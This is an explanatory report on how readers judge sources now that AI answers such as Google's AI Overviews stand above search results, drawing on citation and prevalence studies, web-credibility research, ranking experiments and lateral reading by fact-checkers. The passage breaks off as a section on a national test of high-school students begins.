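# How readers judge sources when AI answers replace search results

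## What changes when a search engine answers instead of listing pages?

A web search engine finds pages that match a query. For roughly twenty-five years it returned them as a ranked list of links, the results page, and readers chose which links to open and which sites to believe. In 2024 Google began to place an AI answer above that list. A language model, a program that has learned to write from large amounts of text, composes this answer in reply to the query, usually from web pages that the search system has just retrieved. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT also search the web and reply in this way. The provider, the company that runs the search engine or chatbot, now writes text for readers as well as ranking other people's pages.

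As a result, readers no longer do the task of judging sources, which raises the question of who does it now and how well. Mario Haim, a communication scientist interviewed in LMU's *AI and search engines* (2025), thinks attention may move from the reliability of the source to the reliability of providers such as Google and OpenAI.

### One question on two kinds of page

A parent whose child has bumped their head might ask Google whether to call a doctor. Each entry on a results page has a title, a web address, a snippet (a line or two of text from the page) and often a date. Some entries are labeled advertisements. The top entry might come from a children's hospital, the next from a national health service and the third from a parenting blog, and the parent can tell them apart before opening any. Google has also begun to put a "Highly Cited" badge on more links to articles that many other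 stories cite, according to its *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*.

Each of these is a trust cue, a visible sign that readers use to judge how reliable a source is. Few people weigh all of them. Most use a heuristic, a quick rule based on one or a few cues, such as taking the first result or preferring a hospital to a blog. Haim told LMU that people do this in a fraction of a second, based on a result's position and on domains they consider dependable, such as Wikipedia or a quality newspaper.

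An AI answer to the same question is a block of prose or bullet points. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and collected the AI Overviews, Google's name for the AI answers on its results page. The Overviews averaged 283 words. Of the 3,481 Overviews, 327 cited nothing, and the rest cited 8.5 sources on average. One of the questions was the parent's. The Overview's advice was to keep the child awake, but none of the pages it cited gave that instruction. A parent reading the answer would have had to open the pages to discover this.

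How many sources a reader sees at first depends on the device. In April 2025, an Overview on a desktop browser highlighted at most three sources, while a phone might show none until the user tapped "Show more" (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*). Google has since restored some of the information about sources. In May 2026 it began placing more links right beside the text they support and, on desktop, showing a preview with the site's name or the page's title when the cursor rests on a link (Budaraju, 2026, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*). In October it added still more links, moved them higher up and added thumbnails to the links at the end of an answer (Gangwar, 2026, *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites*).

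The ordinary results still appear, but further down the page. In August 2026, Google began automatically expanding some AI Overviews, which pushes the results lower (Schwartz, 2026, *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries*). The change was in wide use within days, according to Schoon (2026, *Google is making AI Overviews even bigger on some search queries*).

### How the system makes an answer

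Google first decides whether to answer at all. It says it does so when generated text would add something to the ordinary results and its systems have high confidence in the answer's quality. It withholds answers on sensitive, explicit, dangerous or rapidly evolving topics. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) point out in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that the company doesn't publish the criteria or thresholds, so outsiders can only send queries and count how often answers appear.

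The system then retrieves pages. Google explains in a guide for website owners that the model turns the reader's query into several related ones, a step called query fan-out. For a query about fixing a lawn full of weeds, these might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The searches run at the same time, and Google's ranking systems fetch pages for each from its index, the stored record of the web. Nikola Todorovic, a Google engineer, gave the same account on a podcast covered by Search Engine Journal. A page can therefore enter the answer without ranking for the words the reader typed. This may be why Xu and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the domains cited in Overviews were missing from the first page of results for the same query.

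A page can appear in Google's AI answers only if it is indexed, is eligible to appear with a snippet, and belongs to a site that takes part in Google's generative features. In June 2026 Google began testing a switch that lets site owners opt out of these features, and it promises in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that using the switch will not affect a site's ranking elsewhere in Search. A publisher can therefore appear among the links but not in the answer above them.

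Next, the search engine gives the model the query along with text from the retrieved pages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. It is meant to tie the answer to current documents, because a model without them relies on what it learned in training, which may be out of date or wrong. Even with grounding, the model can still draw on that training when it writes the answer.

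As Xu and colleagues describe it, the design is meant to let a reader follow links from every claim in the answer to a retrieved page. The links may not show where the text came from, however. When Agnoli and colleagues had Overviews graded against marking schemes written by physicians, those without citations earned about the same share of the points for accuracy and completeness as those with citations (40.4% and 39.2%). The retrieved pages may have been dated or at odds with medical consensus, the model may have written mainly from its training, or the system may have produced the text first and then looked for pages that agreed with it. The experiment could not separate these explanations. The difference matters to readers because, in the last case, a citation is closer to an endorsement found afterwards than to a source.

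### Overviews, AI Mode and chatbots

An AI Overview appears with the search results, usually above them, without readers asking for it. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* calls it a core feature that users cannot turn off, though after a search they can choose a "Web" filter that shows only text links.

AI Mode is Google's conversational version of search, where readers can ask follow-up questions. Its queries are about three times longer than traditional searches, according to Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. Chatbots with search, such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's Gemini app, are separate services that people open on purpose. The Gemini app has reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

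Two products from the same company can rely on different pages. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the same queries through Google Search and a Gemini model with search switched on. On average, only 11% of the pages that either the Overview or Gemini returned for a query appeared in both.

Google's search products are getting harder to tell apart. On a phone, a reader who expands an Overview can type a follow-up question and go directly to AI Mode. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like* that a button on Google's home page has toggled between ordinary search and AI Mode since late November 2026. In *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, Haynes (2026) concludes that Overviews, AI Mode and traditional search are becoming one product.

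### How common AI answers are

Published estimates of how often Google shows an AI answer range from under a tenth of searches to nearly all of them, mostly because the studies used different queries. Chapekis and colleagues, at the Pew Research Center, recorded the searches of 900 American adults. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 11,372 queries in 2024 and 2025. The other groups used samples of real queries, lists of trending searches, or test questions.

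| Study | Queries | Date | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aral and colleagues | Fixed set, US | Autumn 2024 | 42% |
| Chapekis and colleagues | All searches by a US panel | March 2025 | 18% |
| Aral and colleagues | Same fixed set, US | 2025 | 67% |
| Grossman and colleagues | 5,000 representative real-user queries | December 2025 | 51.5% |
| Grossman and colleagues | 1,000 complex questions from Reddit | December 2025 | 94.6% |
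| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending queries, US | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,611 health questions, US | September 2026 | 96.4% |

The form of the query matters a great deal. Among the trending queries, 64.7% of those phrased as questions produced an Overview, against 9.5% of the rest. From these rates one can work out that only about 8% of the trending queries were questions. In the fixed set of Aral and colleagues the share was 66%. If the trending list had contained that many questions, its overall rate would have been about 46% instead of 13.7%, so the mix of queries accounts for more than half of the gap between 13.7% and 67%. (The two groups did not define a question in quite the same way, so the calculation is rough.)

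Length has a similar effect. The health questions had a median of 31 words, far more than people usually type into a search box, so the 96.4% figure applies to long, detailed questions. The panel's 18% counts every search as often as people made it, which makes it the closest of these figures to everyday use. But it is more than a year and a half old, and Google has widened the feature considerably since then. None of these figures gives the share of all searches that produce an AI answer today, but for someone who asks a full question, an AI answer has become the normal result.

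Aral and colleagues repeated identical queries, so changed search habits cannot explain the rise in Overviews they found in the United States, from 42% to 67%. The rise reflects Google's decisions or its technology. The clearest case is Covid, where Overviews appeared for 1% of queries in 2024 and 66% in 2025. With only 74 Covid queries in the set, these percentages are imprecise, but the jump is too large to be noise. The researchers link it to the change of US administration. The timing is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it.

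The same group tested 243 countries and territories and found Overviews in 7 of them in 2024 and in 229 in 2025. Worldwide, 58% of health queries received one in 2025. France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba had none. Google now lists Turkey as a place where the feature is available. It does not list France separately, but it does list "Eurozone", so France's status is unclear.

### What a cue is worth

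How much readers lose when cues disappear depends on how good the cues were. A cue is useful to the extent that it turns up more often on reliable sources than on unreliable ones. This is its diagnostic value, and the likelihood ratio measures it:

likelihood ratio = P(cue | reliable) / P(cue | unreliable)

The numerator is the probability that a reliable source shows the cue, and the denominator is the probability that an unreliable one does. A ratio of 1 means the cue carries no information. The cue counts in the source's favour if the ratio is above 1 and against it if the ratio is below 1.

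Suppose that 80% of reliable sites and 60% of unreliable ones have a polished design, which gives a ratio of 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33. Suppose also that 70% of reliable sites and 10% of unreliable ones have a well-known domain, which gives a ratio of 7.

To use the ratio, a reader multiplies it by the odds, before seeing the cue, that the source is reliable. If those odds are even, or 1 to 1, polished design raises them to 1.33 to 1, a probability of 57%. The well-known domain raises them to 7 to 1, or 88%. If only one site in ten on a subject is reliable, the same domain cue raises the probability from 10% to only about 44%.

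Multiplying the two cues' ratios gives 9.3, which turns even odds into a 90% probability that the site is reliable. This is correct only if the cues are independent among reliable sites and among unreliable ones. But well-known sites can usually afford good designers, so a reader who has already recognised the domain learns less from the layout than the multiplication suggests.

AI answers change the ratios. Haim told LMU that AI summaries look the same every time, with one style, one font and smooth wording. If good and bad source pages both end up in the same polished text, the polish has a ratio of 1. Domain names are still useful where the answer shows them, but only to readers who look, and readers rarely open the sources. Members of the panel that Chapekis and colleagues followed clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an Overview. The provider's name may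 help someone choose between Google and OpenAI, but it is the same on Google's good and bad answers, so readers can't use it to distinguish them.

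## What did people look at when they judged a web page?

Readers who open web pages see many more clues about a source than an AI answer shows them. In 1998 the Persuasive Technology Lab at Stanford University, led by the experimental psychologist B.J. Fogg, began to study which of those clues make people believe a website. The lab defined credibility as believability, a visitor's impression of a site, so a credible site could still be wrong.

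### The Stanford studies

The lab's Stanford Web Credibility Project published a survey in 2001, *What Makes Web Sites Credible?* More than 1,400 people in the United States and Europe rated how far 51 features of a website would raise or lower its credibility. They favoured sites that showed who ran them and kept their information current, and marked down sites that made advertising hard to tell from content. But people answering a questionnaire consider every feature it lists, including those they would overlook on a real page.

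In *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?*, Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues (2002) therefore had people visit live websites and say in their own words what mattered. Consumer WebWatch, a project of the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, commissioned the study, and a conference paper followed in 2003. The researchers chose 100 sites, ten in each of ten categories such as health, news and travel. Each of the 2,684 participants visited two sites from one category, chose the one they found more credible, and could comment on each site to explain the choice. Two coders sorted the 2,440 comments by topic, and a third settled their disagreements.

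| Topic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Design look | 46.1% |
| Information design and structure | 28.5% |
| Information focus | 25.1% |
| Company motive | 15.5% |
| Usefulness of the information | 14.8% |
| Accuracy of the information | 14.3% |
| Name recognition and reputation | 14.1% |
| Advertising | 13.8% |
| Bias | 11.6% |
| Writing tone | 9.0% |
| Identity of the site's operator | 8.8% |
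| Site functionality | 8.6% |
| Customer service | 6.4% |
| Past experience with the site | 4.6% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one comment could cover several topics. Four other topics, including readability and affiliations with other organisations, each came up in 3% to 4% of comments. The "design look" category covered layout, typography, images, white space and colour. One participant preferred a site in soothing green, the colour of money, to a rival in jarring purple, and admitted this was superficial.

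People mentioned different things on different kinds of site, and they seem to have adjusted their attention to what could go wrong on each. Design came up in 54.6% of comments on finance sites and 41.8% of those on health sites. Bias came up in 30.2% of comments on news sites, compared with 11.6% overall. Who ran the site came up in 28.9% of comments on charity sites, more than three times the overall rate, and many people asked what happened to donated money.

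A familiar name helped a site but was not essential. Participants compared sites in pairs, and a site gained a point when they judged it more credible and lost a point when they judged it less credible. Its score was the average. Amazon and Barnes & Noble led the shopping sites with +0.42, meaning they won about 71% of their pairings. McMaster-Carr came third with +0.23, ahead of eBay at +0.11, although it was far less well known than most of its competitors.

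Fogg and colleagues had hoped people would judge sites more rigorously, and they gave three reasons why design might have ranked so far ahead of other factors. People tend to assume that what looks good is good, a bias psychologists had long ago found in judgements of other people. Participants took part to earn a $5 donation for a charity, so most had no pressing need for the information and little reason to read closely. "Design look" was also perhaps the broadest coding category. The study's set-up may have added to the effect, since differences in appearance are easy to notice when people compare two unfamiliar sites in quick succession.

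In a parallel study, 15 experts in health and finance assessed the same sites in their own fields. According to Human Factors International, a usability firm, the experts most often cited the name of the site or organisation, followed by the source of the information. Design look came sixth. Knowledge of the subject probably explains much of the difference, but the experts' task also differed, because the researchers asked them for detailed written assessments.

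### Noticing a cue and interpreting it

In April 2002, Consumer WebWatch reported a poll in which 1,500 American internet users considered certain elements, such as a privacy policy, vital to a site's credibility. But in the Stanford study a few months later, fewer than 1% of the comments mentioned a privacy policy.

Fogg, in *Prominence-Interpretation Theory* (2003), reconciled the two results by proposing that an element of a website affects credibility only if the visitor notices it and then makes a judgement about it:

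credibility impact = prominence × interpretation

Prominence is the likelihood that a visitor notices the element. Interpretation is the value, good or bad, that the visitor gives it. Fogg attached no units to either, but invented numbers show the effect of multiplying them. Suppose a privacy policy adds 3 points to a site's credibility for anyone who sees it, but only one visitor in a hundred does. Its average effect is 0.03 points. A handsome layout that adds only 1 point, but that half of all visitors notice, has an average effect of 0.5 points. The pollsters had asked about privacy policies directly, which is equivalent to assuming that every visitor notices them.

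Prominence depends on the visitor's involvement, task and experience, the topic of the site, and individual differences. Fogg thought that involvement, meaning the motivation and ability to look closely, might matter most. Interpretation depends on the visitor's assumptions, knowledge and situation. Someone hurrying to book a flight while at work will resent a pop-up advertisement but might welcome it while browsing for holiday ideas at home. Visitors notice and judge one element after another until they are satisfied with their conclusion or run out of time.

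Fogg also used the theory to explain a 1999 experiment in which typing errors hurt a page's credibility more when readers needed its information more urgently. In Fogg's view, these readers were more involved and so noticed more of the errors. But they may have noticed the same errors as everyone else and judged them more harshly. Both explanations fit the theory, and only a separate measure of what people noticed could show which is right. Written comments don't measure this well, because a visitor may see a link to a privacy policy and think it too ordinary to mention.

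### Six heuristics

Nobody can weigh every element of a page, so people use heuristics. Metzger, Flanagin and Medders (2010) used focus groups with 109 participants in *Social and Heuristic Approaches to Credibility Evaluation Online* and found that most relied on other people to judge credibility. The researchers identified six heuristics, which Metzger and Flanagin (2015) later summarised in *Psychological Approaches to Credibility Assessment Online*.

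Readers who use the reputation heuristic prefer sources whose names they recognise. In the Stanford study, one participant trusted the Mayo Clinic's website because of the clinic's reputation, and another trusted a site less because its name was unfamiliar.

People who use the endorsement heuristic trust what others trust, such as a site that friends recommend or strangers rate highly. Metzger and Flanagin cite research finding that reviews by other customers predict people's trust in an online shop better than the shop's reputation or seals of approval do. A shop has much less control over what hundreds of customers write than over the seals it displays.

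Consistency means agreement between sources. A traveller who finds the same visa rule on two separate websites accepts it and stops looking. Of the six heuristics, this one comes closest to checking whether a claim is true, though it fails if the second site copied the first.

Under the self-confirmation heuristic, people believe information that fits their existing views and dismiss information that does not, however well argued or sourced it is. Someone who is sure that coffee is harmful will find a short article about its dangers more credible than a thorough review that finds none. In their comments, participants in the Stanford study often compared a site with what they had already read or heard on television, but Fogg and colleagues could not tell whether a clash with a participant's beliefs would have made the site seem less credible.

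Expectancy violation usually works against a site. Visitors who find spelling mistakes, or a form that asks for more personal details than it needs, may reject the whole site without reading further. Pazsaz.com, an entertainment site in the Stanford study, often failed to load and lost about 88% of its pairings. The persuasive intent heuristic is to distrust anything that seems to be selling something. For example, a reader might discount medical advice on a page that contains an unexpected advertisement.

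Focus groups reveal the rules that people can put into words. They are less suited to measuring how often people apply each rule, or which rule they follow when two conflict, such as when a well-known name appears on a page full of advertisements.

### Advertising on the page and in the results

Advertising came up in 13.8% of the Stanford comments, and most of these were negative. The share was higher for health sites (21.3%) than for news sites (9.3%), where people perhaps expected advertisements. Pop-ups seemed to lower credibility every time. Participants inferred the owner's motive from the advertisements. One wrote that a site that gave so much space to advertisers probably did not have the reader's interests at heart. Banner advertisements also appeared to reduce the credibility of a page's content in an online experiment by Fogg, Marshall and colleagues (2001), reported in *Web Credibility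 Research*.

Advertising works as a cue only for readers who understand what it implies. Metzger and Flanagin describe a 2006 experiment in which children gave their highest credibility ratings to sites that carried advertising and named no source. Many of them believed that the advertiser had written the page, but they did not trust the site less for it.

Search engines also sell places on the results page. A sponsored result looks much like an ordinary one apart from its label. Readers can take the advertiser's motive into account only if they notice the label and know what it means. Deborah Fallows's *Search Engine Users*, a 2005 survey for the Pew Internet & American Life Project, found that 62% of American searchers were unaware of any distinction between paid and unpaid results, and only about one in six said they could always tell them apart.

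Dirk Lewandowski and colleagues tested this ability in *An Empirical Investigation on Search Engine Ad Disclosure* (2018). They showed Google results pages to a representative sample of 1,000 German users and asked them to mark the advertisements. Only a small percentage could reliably distinguish advertisements from ordinary results. In Fogg's terms, the problem was prominence rather than interpretation. People tend to distrust advertising when they recognise it, but the labels were too inconspicuous to trigger that distrust. Search engines have since changed the labels, so the exact figures apply only to the designs used at the time.

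### Rank as a cue

Participants in the Stanford study went directly to sites the researchers assigned, so the table above has no entry for a site's rank in search results. In ordinary searching, rank affects which pages people see. According to 2014 figures, the first result received 31% of clicks and the first five together more than two-thirds. These figures cannot show that people trust rank, because the first result is often the best one.

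In *In Google we trust*, Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007) secretly changed the order of Google's results. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) describes the method. Students at Cornell University received ten tasks. Half were to find a particular page and half to find a fact, such as the location of the tallest mountain in New York. The students typed their own queries, and a server between them and Google intercepted the results and removed the advertisements. One group saw the results in Google's order, a second saw the top two swapped, and a third saw the whole page in reverse. An eye tracker recorded where they looked. When asked afterwards, none reported suspecting that the results had been altered.

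The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell U Study Reveals Students Trust in Google* (2007) reports that the first link got the most clicks even in the altered lists. Pan and colleagues found that students favoured higher links even when the snippets were less relevant. Students who saw worse lists examined them more closely but did less well. The researchers concluded that students trusted Google's ranking more than their own judgement.

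Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias. They also found that people's choice of link depended on the quality of the surrounding snippets, so a click on a mediocre result may mean only that its neighbours were worse. The experiment was small, with usable eye-tracking data from 16 of the 22 students, or about five for each version of the results page.

*Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?* (Keane, O'Brien and Smyth, 2008) reports a similar test in Dublin, in which 30 science students used a simulated Google to answer 16 questions about computing. Some of the result lists were in reverse order. In the normal order, Google's top result received 70% of first clicks. In the reversed order, that result was at the bottom and received 10%, while the link at the top received 41%. Position therefore partly misled the students, but relevance also mattered, since otherwise the top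 link would have received 70% in both orders. The students could have told the results apart, because a separate group who ranked the same results in random order agreed closely with Google.

Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the Cornell design in Germany in 2016, with 25 students and new tasks, and found a larger role for relevance (*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, 2018). Reversing the order of the results more than doubled the time students spent on the results page, from 16.5 to 37.6 seconds. Google's top result drew up to 80% of first clicks in its normal place and about 50% when it was at the bottom. In the statistical analysis, position influenced where students looked more than relevance did, but relevance had much more influence on what they clicked.

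Users may have become more capable in the decade between the two experiments, as Schultheiß and colleagues suggest, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Most of the German students were studying library science or related subjects, and some had probably taken courses on web searching. They also rated the relevance of each snippet themselves, right after the task, whereas the Cornell team used outside judges. Students may well rate a link as more relevant because they have just clicked on it, which would exaggerate the effect of relevance.

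The tasks may explain why the best result fared so much better at the bottom of the list in Germany than in Dublin. Half of the German tasks were to find a particular page, such as the homepage of Hamburg's zoo, which a reader can recognise by name wherever it appears in the list. All the Dublin tasks were to find facts. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, found a similar difference. When they moved the right result down the page, people took longer and succeeded less often, especially when they were looking for information.

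Keane and colleagues doubted that trust was the whole explanation. Searchers may read from the top and click on the first result that seems good enough, a habit known as satisficing. That would produce the same preference for high positions without any trust in Google, and other experiments had found the preference even in plain text lists. But the Cornell students sometimes chose a higher link after looking at a better one further down, and someone who stopped at the first adequate result would not have looked further. Trust and satisficing probably both contribute.

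All of these experiments measured clicks, and people can click on a page without believing it. Schultheiß and colleagues review other work that provides evidence about belief. In a representative 2012 survey, American searchers generally considered search results accurate and trustworthy, and a 2013 experiment indicated that people treat a high rank as a sign of credibility. Yet search engines estimate credibility mainly from popularity.

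### What people said and what they did

What people said about how they judged pages matched their behaviour most closely on advertising. They said that advertisements put them off, and they rated content as less credible when researchers showed them pages with banner advertisements. On other cues, what people say and what they do differ, usually because they describe themselves as more careful than they are.

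In a University of Heidelberg study summarised by Human Factors International, focus group members confidently said they would judge a health website primarily by its source. When participants then used such sites, none of them opened an "About Us" page. Only 8.8% of the Stanford comments dealt with the site's operator, which suggests that people commonly overlooked the source, although a visitor can sometimes learn who runs a site from its name or logo alone.

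Claims about checking facts are harder to assess, because even the self-reports conflict. In a survey of 3,991 American adults that Metzger and Flanagin describe, double-checking facts and looking for support on other websites were among the careful methods people reported most. The second resembles lateral reading, in which readers leave a page to find out about its publisher. The same people also reported going by gut feeling and deciding quickly. In other surveys, internet users said they verified information only "rarely" to "occasionally", and they tended to choose whichever method took the least time and effort. These reports can all be true, since someone who double-checks facts once a month can truthfully report doing so.

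Observations of behaviour are also biased, because students who look up a mountain for course credit and volunteers who compare websites for a charity lose nothing if they choose badly. Fogg and colleagues expected that people with more at stake, such as someone seeking treatment for a sick relative, would rely less on design but probably not ignore it. Studies that Metzger and Flanagin review support the first part of that prediction. When the information mattered more to people personally, they used more cues and were less likely to judge a site by its looks alone.

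## How well did those signs separate reliable pages from unreliable ones?

The Stanford surveys and the ranking experiments show which cues people used, but not whether those cues led them to accurate pages. To find that out, researchers also need to know which pages are accurate, and few have checked. More often, researchers have watched people judge sites whose owners and motives the researchers already knew.

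### Cues on ordinary pages

In *Indicators of accuracy of consumer health information on the Internet*, Fallis and Frické (2002) tested signs of accuracy on 100 web pages about treating children's fevers at home. They found the pages through Yahoo, AltaVista and Google, and classed each as more or less accurate by comparing it with authoritative medical advice. They then recorded which signs recommended in published guidelines appeared on each page, and calculated a likelihood ratio for each sign.

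Three signs were linked to accuracy: an address ending in .org, a copyright notice, and the HONcode logo, a seal that the Health On the Net Foundation gave to health sites that followed its code of conduct. Many of the recommended signs showed no link with accuracy, including a named author, even one with medical credentials. Neither out-of-date content nor advertising showed a link with inaccuracy on this topic, although people in the Stanford study often marked health sites down for their advertisements.

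With only 100 pages, the researchers could have missed a weak relationship, and testing many signs at once can produce a match by chance. Later work supports the seal more than any other sign. *Readability and Quality of Online Information on Osteoarthritis* covers 37 websites, 16 of them certified, and *Transjugular intrahepatic portosystemic shunt (TIPS) procedure* covers 81 websites about a liver operation, 25 of them certified. In both samples, the certified sites scored higher on two standard quality scales. But on one of those scales, sites earn points for naming authors and sources, which the code of conduct also required, so the seal and the score were bound to agree to some extent.

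### Why cheap signs lose their value

Fallis and Frické thought it would be valuable to tell both readers and publishers which signs indicate accuracy, but publishers of inaccurate pages can use the same list, and a copyright notice takes seconds to type. If 60% of accurate pages and 20% of inaccurate ones carried a notice, the likelihood ratio would be 3, and seeing the notice would raise the probability that a page is accurate from 50% to 75%. If publishers of inaccurate pages then added the notice until 55% of their pages had it, the ratio would fall to about 1.09 and the probability to 52%.

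Warranting theory, which Joseph Walther and Malcolm Parks proposed in 2002 to explain how people judge strangers they meet online, describes how people allow for this kind of manipulation. Information has a high warranting value if the observer thinks the person it describes could not have manipulated it. For example, *Self-Generated Versus Other-Generated Statements and Impressions in Computer-Mediated Communication* (Walther, Van Der Heide and colleagues, 2009) suggests that a photograph taken by a newspaper photographer should count for more than one the person supplied. It also cites Judith Donath's point that claiming to be muscular in a text chat takes much less effort than looking muscular in person.

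The same researchers made mock Facebook profiles in which the owner's statements conflicted with comments from friends. When 125 students judged how attractive the owner was, the friends' comments overrode the owner's statements. When 115 students judged how outgoing the owner was, the results were less clear, partly because negative remarks carried extra weight whoever made them.

An outsider's claim is less trustworthy if the outsider has something to gain. DeAndrea and Vendemia (2019), in *The Influence of Self-Generated and Third-Party Claims Online*, argue that people care who controls information because they want to know who benefits from it. Readers may therefore discount a competitor's complaint about a business but believe the business when it admits a fault. They also describe a 2018 experiment in which people discounted the same customer praise more when it appeared on the business's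 own website than on a site the owner did not control.

A website's publisher controls the layout, the logo, the list of references and the "About" text, but has much less control over what a newspaper or an encyclopaedia writes about it. Warranting theory describes what people find convincing, which need not be accurate, but how hard a sign is to fake matters to both its persuasiveness and its accuracy. People judging websites, however, often forget to ask who controls what they are looking at.

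### Fact-checkers, historians and students

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 45 people judge live websites. Ten were professional fact-checkers, ten were historians with doctorates, and 25 were first-year students at Stanford, which had rejected 95% of applicants the year before. The researchers included historians because historians evaluate sources for a living. Participants thought aloud, and the researchers reminded them before each task that they could leave the page and search elsewhere.

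In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two medical organisations, with up to five minutes for each site. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians, which broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, has an estimated 200 to 500 members and one full-time employee. The College's article advised schools not to single out any group of students as especially at risk, although research that Wineburg and McGrew cite shows that gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender students are bullied more than their peers.

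In another task, they had five minutes to evaluate minimumwage.com. The site presents itself as a project of the Employment Policies Institute, a "nonprofit research organization", but both are products of Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels. Anyone who had not reached the institute's website after five minutes got a hint that someone else was paying for the site, and three more minutes to find out who.

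| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the Academy more reliable than the College | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 25 |
| Average time before leaving the College's first page | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Never left that page | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Traced minimumwage.com to Berman | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
| Average time to do so | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

The averages cover only the people who left the page or found the firm. Fifteen of the 25 students thought the splinter group was the more reliable organisation.

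### Lateral reading on minimumwage.com

One fact-checker spent six seconds on the article, which argued that higher wages would raise food prices and eliminate jobs. She clicked on "About", found the name of the Employment Policies Institute and opened its website in a new tab. She called the bland description there "profoundly not helpful". After just over half a minute, she opened another tab and searched for the institute's name.

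She skipped the first four results and chose an entry on SourceWatch, a wiki about lobbying and public relations, which described the institute as one of several front groups created by a PR firm. The entry quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the institute's address and seen no sign of an office. To check the entry, she followed its citation to a National Public Radio story and searched the text for the institute's name. It took her a little over two minutes to learn who was behind the site, and she went back to it only after that.

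Wineburg and McGrew call leaving a site to check it elsewhere "lateral reading," because the new tabs open side by side across the browser. The fact-checkers visited an average of six sites before reaching a conclusion. Most of the others read vertically, staying on the site and working down the page. After five minutes, 80% of the students had spent no time finding out who ran minimumwage.com. One student spent two minutes on an interactive map of state wages, longer than he had spent on the article.

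Leaving the site is not enough if the reader searches badly. One historian opened a new tab after a minute and typed "minimum wage.com" with a space and no quotation marks. Every result came from the organisation she was trying to investigate. She added "conservative?", got another useless page of results and went back to reading the site.

### Why careful reading misled educated people

The historians read the College's article much like a scholarly paper. Seven of the ten commented on its references, and several said the references made them trust it more. Reviewers and editors may check the references in a journal article, but a website's owner can list anything they like. Six of the College's ten references were to refereed journals, and the others included an online dictionary and two Yahoo News blogs. Even a real citation may not support the text. Francis Collins, a former director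 of the US National Institutes of Health, had complained that the College took passages from his book out of context.

Students were more likely to mention the headings, the bullet points, the logo and the lack of banner ads. One saw the .org address and guessed that a government agency might have helped pay for the site, although anyone can register one.

The facts readers needed were on other sites, so reading the page more carefully would not have solved the problem. The College's article included the phrase "no group should be singled out". One fact-checker returned to it after reading about the organisation and recognised the phrase as a way to avoid mentioning gay students or students of colour. He said he would never have known this from the article alone.

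Wineburg and McGrew chose sites whose appearance was misleading, so their results cannot show how often the same cues fail on ordinary pages. This may be why a .org address was associated with accuracy among the fever pages but misled people here, since a sign that works on average can still fail on a page built to exploit it. The scoring also favoured people who identified the organisation, which is what fact-checkers do at work, and each professional group had only ten members. But the fact-checkers all reached the right answer on both sites, and such a large gap between them and the other groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

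### The CRAAP test and its critics

Many students have learned to evaluate websites with a checklist called the CRAAP test, which librarians at California State University, Chico, devised in 2004. The letters stand for currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. Lowe, Macy and colleagues (2021) call it ubiquitous, and Kalaczynski's *Evaluating Information* (2025), a guide for college students, still teaches it.

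In *A Short History of CRAAP* (Hapgood, 2018), the web literacy expert Mike Caulfield traces the criteria to the rules libraries used for choosing reference works. A librarian choosing between encyclopaedias can usually assume that each has a real publisher and a serious purpose, but a reader cannot assume this about an unknown website.

Jennifer Fielding explains in C&RL News that students who use the test examine the site itself. They look for named authors and their credentials, read the "About Us" page, and check whether the links work and when the site was last updated. The test doesn't explicitly encourage them to leave the site. The College's article would do well on these checks because a doctor wrote it, it is on the right subject, it has references, and the College says its purpose is to produce "sound policy, based upon the best available research".

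Joel Breakstone, who studies digital literacy with Wineburg, told the TeachLab podcast that students often make mistakes because they use strategies they were taught, and that the CRAAP test directs them to parts of a website that are easy to manipulate. In *Yes, Digital Literacy. But Which One?* (2016), a post on his blog Hapgood, Caulfield recalls that students at Keene State College did well on exercises after two days of lessons on authority, bias and the CRAAP test, but then cited plainly unreliable websites in their papers.

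One reply to this criticism is that the test was meant for a narrower job, helping students with little background knowledge to choose sources that met an assignment's rules on date and format. The test is also easy to remember, and readers are free to leave the page to answer its questions. Kalaczynski's guide lists the question of who is responsible for the information under "authority", and the fact-checkers wanted to know the same thing. In a 2021 experiment, Adeva Jane Esparrago-Kalidas found that the test improved students' evaluations of sources, though many still had trouble telling legitimate organisations from imitations.

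The questions are sound, but students can answer most of them from the publisher's own claims, and a site that imitates a legitimate organisation will supply the answers. It is less certain how much harm the checklist does, because Wineburg and McGrew told people to do whatever they normally would, not to use the checklist, so the errors they saw do not show its effects. The historians probably trusted references because they were trained as scholars.

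### A national test of high-school students

Between June 2018 and May 2019, the Stanford History Education Group, which included Wineburg and Breakstone, tested 3,446 American high-school students whose demographic profile matched the country's. *Students' Civic Online Reasoning* reports their results on six exercises, which they did with a live internet connection.

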